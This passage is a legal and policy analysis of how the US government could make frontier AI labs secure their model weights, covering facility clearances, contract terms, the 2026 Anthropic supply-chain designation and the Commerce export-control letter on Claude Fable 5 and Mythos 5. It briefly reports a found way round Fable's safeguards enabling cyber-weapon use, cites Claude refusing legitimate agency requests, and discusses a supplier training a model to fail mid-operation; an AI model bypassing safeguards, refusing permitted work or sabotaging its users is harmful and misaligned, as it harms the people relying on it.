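6. DCSA grants the clearance. The company still needs separate approval to store classified material, and another approval for any computer system that handles it.

A cleared lab might therefore keep nothing classified on its premises, if its engineers did all their classified work at government sites.

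DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, reports that the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. Key managers must first get personal clearances, so the wait for those gives a better idea of the delay. For contractors in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, the fastest 90% of cases took 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* gives government-wide averages for the fastest 90% of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret. DCSA has since begun reporting the average for all cases, which is 243 days for Top Secret. ClearanceJobs warns against reading the change from 227 to 243 as a slowdown of that size.

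Accrediting a building can take longer than clearing the people who work in it. At a March 2026 meeting of the programme's advisory committee, an industry representative said that facility accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months (NISPPAC, 2026). DCSA took 64 days on average to authorise a classified computer system. The agency can speed up the process by granting an interim clearance, but the lab has no right to one.

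### Foreign owners and investors

DCSA treats a company as under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to affect its management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The foreign interest need not use that power. DCSA considers, among other things, the size of the stake, whether a foreign government owns or controls the foreign interest, and the record of the country involved in spying on the United States.

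The remedy depends mostly on how much power the foreign owner has.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | Effect on the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director, and no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board certifies each year that the owner has no access to classified information |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | The owner keeps its seat, and at least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
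| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority. Top Secret work usually needs a further finding that access serves the national interest |
| Effective control, and the company wants no limits on its classified work | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares, though the owner may keep a veto over major steps such as a merger |

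A foreign sovereign wealth fund with 5% of a lab and no board seat would probably require only the first of these. Foreign investors are therefore unlikely to prevent a clearance unless they control the lab or their government particularly worries US officials.

A lab's foreign business could be a bigger obstacle to clearance than its shareholders. DCSA may ask a company to change its loans or contracts with foreigners, or to reduce its foreign income, which would be difficult for a lab with customers around the world. The paperwork could also be slow. At the March meeting, an industry member complained that companies took months to answer one question on the form, about "any agreements with foreign persons". The lab's easiest solution might be to put its classified work in a separate subsidiary, because DCSA processes parents and subsidiaries separately and the parent needs its own clearance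 only if the agency requires it.

### One lab, two copies of the same model

The 1993 order limits the programme to classified information that agencies release to contractors, licensees and grantees. The manual also covers classified information that contractors develop, but it keeps the usual limits on what officials may classify. Clearing a company does not change the classification status of what it already owns.

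Suppose the lab agrees to run its model for a defense agency on servers in a locked room at one of its own datacentres. It copies the weights into the room, and twelve engineers look after them.

| Part of the lab | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|
| The locked room | Yes. DCSA must approve the lab's arrangements for protecting classified material there |
| The servers and network inside it | Yes. DCSA must authorise the system, and the lab must monitor its users |
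| The agency's classified prompts and the model's classified answers | Yes |
| The copy of the weights in the room | In practice yes, because it sits on a classified system |
| The twelve engineers | Yes. They need clearances, nondisclosure agreements and continuing checks |
| The lab's senior management official | Yes, even if that person never enters the room |
| Other directors | They need clearances or a formal exclusion |
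| The original weights on the commercial network | No |
| Code and training methods on the commercial network | No |
| The researchers training the next model | No, unless they need the agency's classified data |

An uncleared foreign researcher could lawfully open one copy of the weights but would commit a security violation by opening the other, even if the two copies were identical. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect the agency's secrets, because only one of the copies is kept near them.

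Some duties also apply to a cleared company's commercial work. The company must promptly tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage "at any of its locations", even if the spy was not after anything classified. A cleared lab that found a foreign agent trying to copy its commercial weights would therefore have to report it. DCSA's inspectors may also examine all areas under the company's control, sometimes without notice, but only to check that it is protecting classified information and following the manual.

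Mistakes can also bring commercial equipment under the rules. If an engineer copied a classified log onto the training cluster to fix a bug, the lab would have to contain and report the spill. The agency that owned the data would then decide whether the lab could clean the affected drives or had to destroy them. A lab has a strong commercial reason to keep its classified and commercial systems well apart, which also keeps most of its business outside the program.

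### What is public about the frontier labs

Public reports contain more information about where frontier models run than about who at the labs holds a clearance, partly because the program's manual forbids companies from advertising their facility clearances. Companies may still state in a job advert that the post requires a personal clearance.

The Pentagon has run Anthropic's models on its classified networks and has agreements to use other companies' AI on them. The Pentagon's plans for training models on classified data would keep most company staff away from the data.

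None of this requires a lab to clear its research staff. Government employees or an already cleared contractor can operate the model, with a few of the lab's engineers on call. Labs may soon need even fewer secure facilities of their own. Congress has authorised a pilot scheme, meant for small contractors and universities, in which companies do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared systems. If frontier labs used similar services, classified work would require even fewer changes to the buildings where they train their models.

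### Clearing a whole research staff

In AI 2027, the government uses OpenBrain's contract to require security clearances for everyone who works on its models. The program's manual makes this harder by limiting a company's clearance requests to the minimum number of employees its classified work needs and prohibiting it from building up "a cache of cleared employees". For example, a contract to run one model in one room would not justify clearing hundreds of researchers.

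The government could get around this by giving the researchers a real need for classified information. If it paid the lab to train a new model and classified the weights, everyone who worked with the weights would need a clearance. But this would protect only the new model, not the lab's existing commercial one.

Suppose the government did this with a lab of 500 researchers, 200 of them not US citizens, and wanted them all cleared to Top Secret. Only the 300 citizens could apply. A Defense Department official told the March meeting that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, so perhaps six of the 300 would fail. More could fail at a lab where many people have close family abroad. At the contractor speeds above, the fastest 270 would wait about seven and a half months and the other 30 longer, unless DCSA gave them temporary access.

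The 200 non-citizens could not get Top Secret access, no matter how long they had lived in the country. A company can request only a limited access authorization for them, which goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information and nuclear secrets. DCSA grants these only in rare cases, when someone has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. Some leading AI researchers might meet that test. But the information must also be releasable to the person's country of citizenship, which would rule out most classified work for a Chinese citizen.

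The lab would therefore have to take two-fifths of its researchers off the project. It could move them to unclassified models, but then its best foreign staff would be working on weights that the programme did not protect. Export controls separately limit what a lab may show foreign staff, even if it has no classified contract.

### Could clearances become a general security regime?

The case for using clearances this way is that the system already exists and companies are used to it. The government has inspectors, approved standards for rooms and networks, and a process for vetting staff, so it would not have to design these for AI. It would only have to persuade labs to move their main model weights into cleared facilities.

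Under the manual, a company can get or keep a clearance only if it does not, in DCSA's judgment, "pose an unacceptable risk to national security interests". DCSA might be able to say that a lab fails this test if a foreign state could easily steal its commercial weights, and refuse a clearance until the lab improved its security. The lab would answer that the programme exists to safeguard classified information, so the risk must concern classified information. The lab has the better reading, since the first section of the 1993 order states that purpose. A president could amend the order, but a condition about commercial weights would still bind only companies that wanted a clearance.

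Facility clearances are hard to impose on an unwilling lab because the programme depends on consent. A lab can decline to be sponsored. Once cleared, it can ask the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) to end the clearance. It would then have to return or dispose of the classified material, but it would keep its own weights. If a company ignores the rules, DCSA can at most revoke its clearance, after which the programme has no power over the company.

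The threat of having a clearance suspended is enough to make most defense contractors comply. While a clearance is suspended (the manual's term is "invalidated"), the company cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, and can continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. A firm that makes only missiles would do almost anything to avoid this. A frontier lab with mostly private customers would weigh losing those contracts against having to rebuild its security and exclude foreign researchers. Anthropic kept selling its models to the public while the Pentagon was moving classified work off them, so losing that work need not close a lab. But this is only one case, and a lab that depended more on the military might comply.

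The government could also offer a lab intelligence about who is attacking it, which might tempt the lab more than contract money. But receiving this intelligence would not require a full facility clearance. The Department of Homeland Security can approve companies to receive classified information under a critical infrastructure programme, and agencies can give named individuals access outside the National Industrial Security Program. A lab could therefore learn a good deal about its attackers without bringing its weights under DCSA's rules.

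It is also uncertain how well the programme would stop a top-priority foreign operation. GAO found that DCSA recorded 815 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared facilities in fiscal year 2025. Those figures don't show how many secrets were lost, and a system without inspections would have recorded fewer problems. The rate of inspection is more worrying. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but DCSA carried out only about 4,600 reviews that year, and at that pace it would take nearly three years to visit all 12,500 facilities once. DCSA could review frontier labs first, but its industrial security staff of 479 would need to include people who understand large training clusters.

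### The test order under the programme

The lab in the test order has no clearance, and its federal contracts are all unclassified. If it refuses, the government cannot use the programme to impose any of the five demands. A sponsor could nominate the lab for a clearance, but the process would stop when the lab declined to supply documents or name its security officials. Inspectors would also have no authority to enter, because the 1993 order allows inspections only under the terms of a contract, licence, grant or regulation, and the manual's inspection rules cover only companies in the programme.

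If the lab agrees to host a classified copy of its model, the rules cover all five demands for that copy, but four of the demands still would not apply to the original weights. The lab could leave those weights on an ordinary network, let uncleared and foreign researchers work on them, publish them, and train the next version wherever it liked. Some engineers working on the commercial model might be vetted, but only because they were also cleared to work on the classified copy.

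A facility clearance would meet the demand for breach reports and inspections a little better, because a cleared company must tell the FBI about suspected espionage at any of its locations. But an attack that looked like ordinary crime might go unreported. If only a small subsidiary of the lab held the clearance, the duty would cover the subsidiary's locations but not the parent company's datacentres, where the original weights would be.

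## Security terms in government contracts, and excluding a supplier

A contract can require a company to protect unclassified information, which avoids the main weakness of facility clearances. A December 2025 law directs the Pentagon to write security terms for its AI suppliers, and it expressly covers model weights. The government can also exclude a supplier it considers a security risk, as it did with Anthropic in March 2026. But a lab can turn down a contract, and excluding a lab does not protect its weights.

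### How a contract imposes security

The Pentagon's rules for unclassified information show how this works. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defense data, such as drawings of a weapon part, must meet 110 published security requirements and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Pentagon used to rely largely on companies' own assurances, but it now checks them through a scheme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. It finalised the scheme in autumn 2025, and Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* expects it to apply to the whole defense industry. The process runs roughly like this:

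1. The Pentagon states, when it offers a contract, which of three security levels the company must meet.
2. The company assesses itself or, for more sensitive data, brings in an outside assessor. Government assessors handle the highest level.
3. The company passes the requirements on to subcontractors that handle the data.
4. A senior executive confirms each year that the company still complies. If the company knowingly lies, the government can sue it for three times its losses.

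These duties apply to systems that hold Pentagon data. A lab that keeps a Pentagon document on one server must protect that server, but the weights it trained for its own business are not Pentagon data. The government's approval of cloud services has a similar gap, because it covers the service that the government uses but not the network where a company trains its models. In June 2025, for example, officials authorised Claude for the most sensitive unclassified government work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

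### What Congress told the Pentagon to require

Section 1513 of the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 protects the AI system itself. It requires the defense secretary to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the defense department acquires, and then to amend the department's contracting rules, or take similar action, so that suppliers have to follow it (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The section applies to any company whose agreement with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting such AI.

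The framework covers model weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms" that went into the system. It must address theft and tampering, and give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest level must require protection similar to that of national security systems, such as the networks the military uses for intelligence and command. This level comes close to the test order's first demand.

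A lab might argue that the section applies only to the copy of the model it supplies to the Pentagon, because the stated purpose is to reduce risks to the department from using AI and the requirements must be "narrowly tailored" where practicable. The government could reply that the definition covers the weights of a model it has acquired, wherever the lab keeps them, and that Congress wanted security in proportion to the harm that theft of the technology would cause. The government seems to have the better reading where the lab's own copy is identical to the Pentagon's, because securing only one would not prevent someone from stealing the other. It would have more difficulty extending the rules to the lab's next model, which the department has not yet bought.

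The section is less clear about disloyal employees, because it mentions insider threats only in connection with the Defense Department's own workforce. But its list of risks is not exhaustive, and a framework against theft would almost certainly have to cover the people who can open the file.

Security terms in government contracts might not bind labs that sell through other companies. The Pentagon has used a government version of Claude through partners' platforms since March 2025, and a lab with only this kind of arrangement might have no agreement with the department. The contracting rules would have to make the partner pass the security requirements on to the lab.

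Section 1513 set only one deadline, for a progress report due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It set none for the framework or the contracting rules, and labs have no obligations under the section until the Pentagon writes those rules. The secretary must also weigh better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives him a reason to choose a lower standard. Section 1512 required a cybersecurity policy within 180 days and a report by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), but it concerns the AI that the department itself uses.

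The stalled fiscal year 2027 bill may add reporting provisions. A subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, includes a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, as well as a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Compulsory reports from suppliers would help with the test order's fourth demand.

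### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Officials used two laws against Anthropic. Both let the Pentagon exclude a technology supplier on security grounds, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage an information technology product, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
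| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Much the same |
| Procedure | Consult officials, decide in writing and explain the decision to Congress. Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Notify the company and consider its response first, unless national security is too urgent |
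| Reach | National security systems, and technology bought for them | The agency's purchases of covered technology, including what contractors use in its work |

The Pentagon's standard contract notice, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), warns bidders that section 3252 lets it consider secret intelligence about them and their suppliers. Neither law lets an agency order a supplier to change anything. The agency can only stop buying the supplier's products and stop its own contractors from using them in the agency's work.

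### The designation of Anthropic

Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, the Pentagon began pressing Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

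On 27 February 2026, shortly before Hegseth's deadline for agreement, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon completed formal designations under both laws on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract.

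Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The government argued that AI models are opaque, so the Pentagon has to trust whoever trains them. It reasoned that a supplier that disapproved of a military operation could train a later version of its model to fail at a critical moment. Officials cited Claude's refusals of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael's memo also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped this claim. The think tank lawyer Joel Thayer, siding with the government, stressed the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026),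 in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

Anthropic answered that it could not reach or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the department tested every new version before using it. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The company had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael told Anthropic's chief executive by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a potential saboteur.

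On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 deals with covert sabotage and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never told Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered, and its risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin also found that officials had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticising them and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

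The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function and treated the supplier's motive as irrelevant. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

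Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but it may not enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. However, the courts gave conflicting accounts of why the government acted.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks a different outcome is more likely than usual, given the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

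### Exclusion as leverage over a supplier's policies

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it easier for the Pentagon to turn a contract dispute into a security designation. Henderson wrote that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same could happen to a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

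If the Pentagon made SL4 security an essential contract term and the lab in the test order refused it, the government would have a stronger case for excluding it than it had against Anthropic. The 2018 law covers what "any person" might do to a product, and that person could be a foreign spy who breaks into the lab, so the government would not have to argue that the lab was manipulating its own model. Section 3252 might apply too, because a hostile state is plainly an adversary, and poor security could let it alter a model before the military installs it.

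Theft alone fits these laws less well. A spy who only copies the weights doesn't change the Pentagon's version, although he could study his copy for weaknesses to exploit. The government would have a stronger argument if it said that anyone able to copy the weights might also be able to change them.

The lab would find it hard to claim retaliation. Anthropic had criticised the government in public, and Lin relied partly on officials' insults as evidence that they were punishing it for that criticism. A lab that quietly refused to rebuild its network would have no similar evidence. The lab could still argue that the government had a less intrusive option, such as testing each model before installing it or helping the lab fix the weakness. The D.C. Circuit spent little time on Anthropic's version of this argument.

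### What a lab would lose by refusing

Giving up federal contracts would cost a leading lab very little. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. That is 0.2% of revenue for a lab with annual revenue of $50 billion (a round number for illustration). Ten agreements of the same size would come to 2%.

Exclusion could cost the lab much more, because other companies build its models into their own government work. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". If that meant $3 billion, the lab with $50 billion in revenue would lose 6% of that revenue.

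The government did not rebut Anthropic's estimate, but the company had an interest in a high figure, and the estimate included the boycott that Lin struck down. Anthropic could also have losses that are harder to count, because some customers may avoid a company with this label even if they do no government work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it called the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

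A reasonable guess is that a lab of this size would lose less than 1% of its revenue by declining a few contracts, and perhaps several per cent if the government excluded it as a supplier. It might well accept either loss rather than comply with the security terms.

### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

The government has broad freedom to choose its suppliers, but less freedom to use contracts to regulate the rest of their business. Several federal appeals courts blocked President Biden's 2021 requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against covid, largely because the procurement law he relied on was about buying goods and services efficiently. A president who used the same law to demand SL5 from every AI company with a federal contract would face a similar objection. Section 1513 gives the Pentagon a firmer basis because Congress expressly told it to set security terms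 for AI, but the section covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires.

The Constitution also limits the conditions the government can attach to its money when they restrict speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. The Pentagon could therefore probably forbid a lab from publishing details of a model built for the military. It would have much more trouble requiring the lab to publish none of its research as a condition of a small contract.

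### The test order as a contract

The government usually cannot add major duties to an existing contract for a commercial product unless the supplier agrees, so it would have to put the test order's demands into a renewal or a new contract. If the lab signed, the contract's security terms could cover more of its business than a facility clearance would.

Breach reports and inspections would be the easiest terms to justify, because defense contractors already accept them for other data. Section 1513 also supports requiring a lab to protect model weights from foreign states, and this arguably extends to the commercial copy of any model the Pentagon acquires. A contract could require background checks on everyone who can access those weights, even if the lab does no classified work.

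The Pentagon could also make the lab keep foreign researchers away from the model. US immigration law lets an employer discriminate by citizenship when a federal contract requires it, so the lab would have a defence against some claims those researchers might bring. A ban on publishing would be harder to justify, because Section 1513 deals with theft and "unintended exposure", and a deliberate release of weights or methods is neither.

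Moving training to an approved site would work best for a model that the Pentagon commissioned, because the contract would exist before training began. When the Pentagon buys a finished model, the lab has already trained it somewhere else. The contract could then set physical standards for storing the weights, but could not undo a theft that happened during training.

If the lab refused to sign, the Pentagon could buy from a competitor and, if it made the required findings, exclude the lab's models from defense work. Neither step would require the lab to change how it protects its weights.

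## Export controls and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Under export control law, the Commerce Department can require a lab to get permission before it serves customers abroad or lets foreign employees work on its models, even if the lab has turned down a Pentagon contract. Commerce did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, and the company shut off its two newest models worldwide the same evening. The legal basis for the order is doubtful, because a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights. The law applies more clearly when someone does receive them, such as a foreign researcher at the lab.

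### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. The Act defines technology to include information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). A blueprint for a jet engine would qualify, as would an engineer's spoken explanation of it.

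Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so a researcher with a green card can see controlled technology without a licence.

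BIS normally controls an item by adding it to a public list, which applies to every company. It can instead send one company a private "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a specified export. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, often before publishing a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

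The regulations exempt software that its owner has widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption, since the public could use one of the two models. The argument looks weak for the weights, which Anthropic never released. A lab that let anyone download its weights could rely on the exemption with much more confidence.

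Suppose Commerce required a licence to export a particular lab's weights to any country. The table shows how the rules would probably apply.

| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The lab copies the weights to a datacentre in Japan | Yes |
| A Canadian researcher on a work visa opens the file in San Francisco | Probably, as a deemed export to Canada |
| A Canadian colleague with a green card opens the same file | No |
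| A customer in Paris asks the model a question | Disputed, though Commerce's older guidance suggests not |
| The lab posts the weights for anyone to download | Published weights are exempt, but Commerce might argue that posting them was itself an export |
| A foreign spy copies the weights from the lab's network | The lab would say that it had sent nothing |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce has put model weights on its control list once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also capped chip exports by country. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

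The formal rescission came only in November 2026, in a new rule on chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). So when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still included a control on weights, but the department had been promising for a year not to enforce it. Its letter relied on other provisions.

### The letter of 12 June

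Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

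Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. With that information, it might be able to obey a future order by blocking only foreigners.

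The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second provision before (The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

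### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, but he did not say what it would use them for. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out a fuller version of the government's case, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused.

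Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and that it had seen no evidence of a harmful result. It objected that withdrawing models over problems this small would stop nearly every new release in the industry. After two weeks of testing, it added that weaker models, including some from other developers, could match Fable's output in Amazon's report. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

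The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's tests matter a great deal under the first approach but very little under the second. The tests were also the company's own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks", but outsiders cannot tell whether that evaluation contradicts Anthropic's results without seeing it.

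Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Otherwise, both sides described a dispute about what users could get the model to do, and neither said Anthropic had guarded the weights badly.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so on paper Anthropic's foreign engineers still needed a licence to use it, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

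Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's letter of that date listed what Anthropic had agreed to do in return, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

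Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work were meant to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove (2026)). His description is too vague to show what would count as a breach.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to share information about serious misuse quickly, and to devote staff and computing power to joint research. It also offered to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. None of the published commitments expressly requires Anthropic to improve the security of its model weights.

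### Is remote use of a model an export?

To justify cutting off foreign customers, Commerce has to show that the model is an item under the regulations, that a customer who gets an answer from it has received the model or some controlled technology, and that the danger is serious enough to require a licence for customers everywhere.

Whether a model is an item depends on what "the model" means. Commerce had controlled weights before, but according to Mondaq it had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Information is technology only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using something else, and the letter didn't name anything that Fable was necessary for. Commerce could reasonably answer that a model is software, which is an item in its own right, but that would complicate the government's case against foreigners inside the United States.

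It is much harder to show that the customer receives anything controlled. The customer sends a question and gets text back, while the weights, code and architecture stay on the company's servers. Commerce's guidance supports the lab. BIS told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website when it wrote to Anthropic. In 2016 it explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

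The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of what the model does, the government could argue that giving someone access to the model gradually releases it.

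Harvard Law Review answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code that a computer can run. An expert can sometimes laboriously work backwards from object code to the source, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If sharing object code doesn't count as releasing the source, it is hard to see why sharing a model's answers should count as releasing its weights just because they can be used for distillation.

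The comparison isn't perfect. The exclusion for object code concerns foreigners inside the United States, so it is less relevant to customers abroad. Distillation is also more than a theoretical possibility, since Anthropic says its competitors already do it at scale. But a distiller ends up with a new model, usually with different weights, and has never had the original file. Distillation may harm the country nearly as much as theft, but the test under the regulations is whether the company released the item.

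Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which some of the model's answers are themselves technology. For example, if Fable explained how to build a controlled cyber tool, the explanation might be information necessary to develop that tool, and the customer would plainly have received it. This theory fits the regulations better, but it would justify controls only on particular answers, and most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. To ban all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

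The order's scope is also difficult to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce could argue that, under a narrower order, a Chinese agency would use an account in Canada. That risk might justify strict identity checks, but it hardly justifies treating every Canadian customer as a probable agent.

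In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because is-informed letters don't follow the procedure for licences (S&P Global (2026)). His answer may be enough for section 744.22, but it is less convincing for the 2018 Act, which the letter also cited and which has its own procedure.

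The government had a weak case for banning all foreign use of Fable. An agency can change its guidance on remote use, but it would normally have to explain the change, and a private letter to one company is a poor place to do that.

### Weights and foreign staff

Most of these problems disappear when someone gets the weights themselves. A company that sends weights to a foreign datacentre has exported them in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein thinks weights are the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review agrees that giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release.

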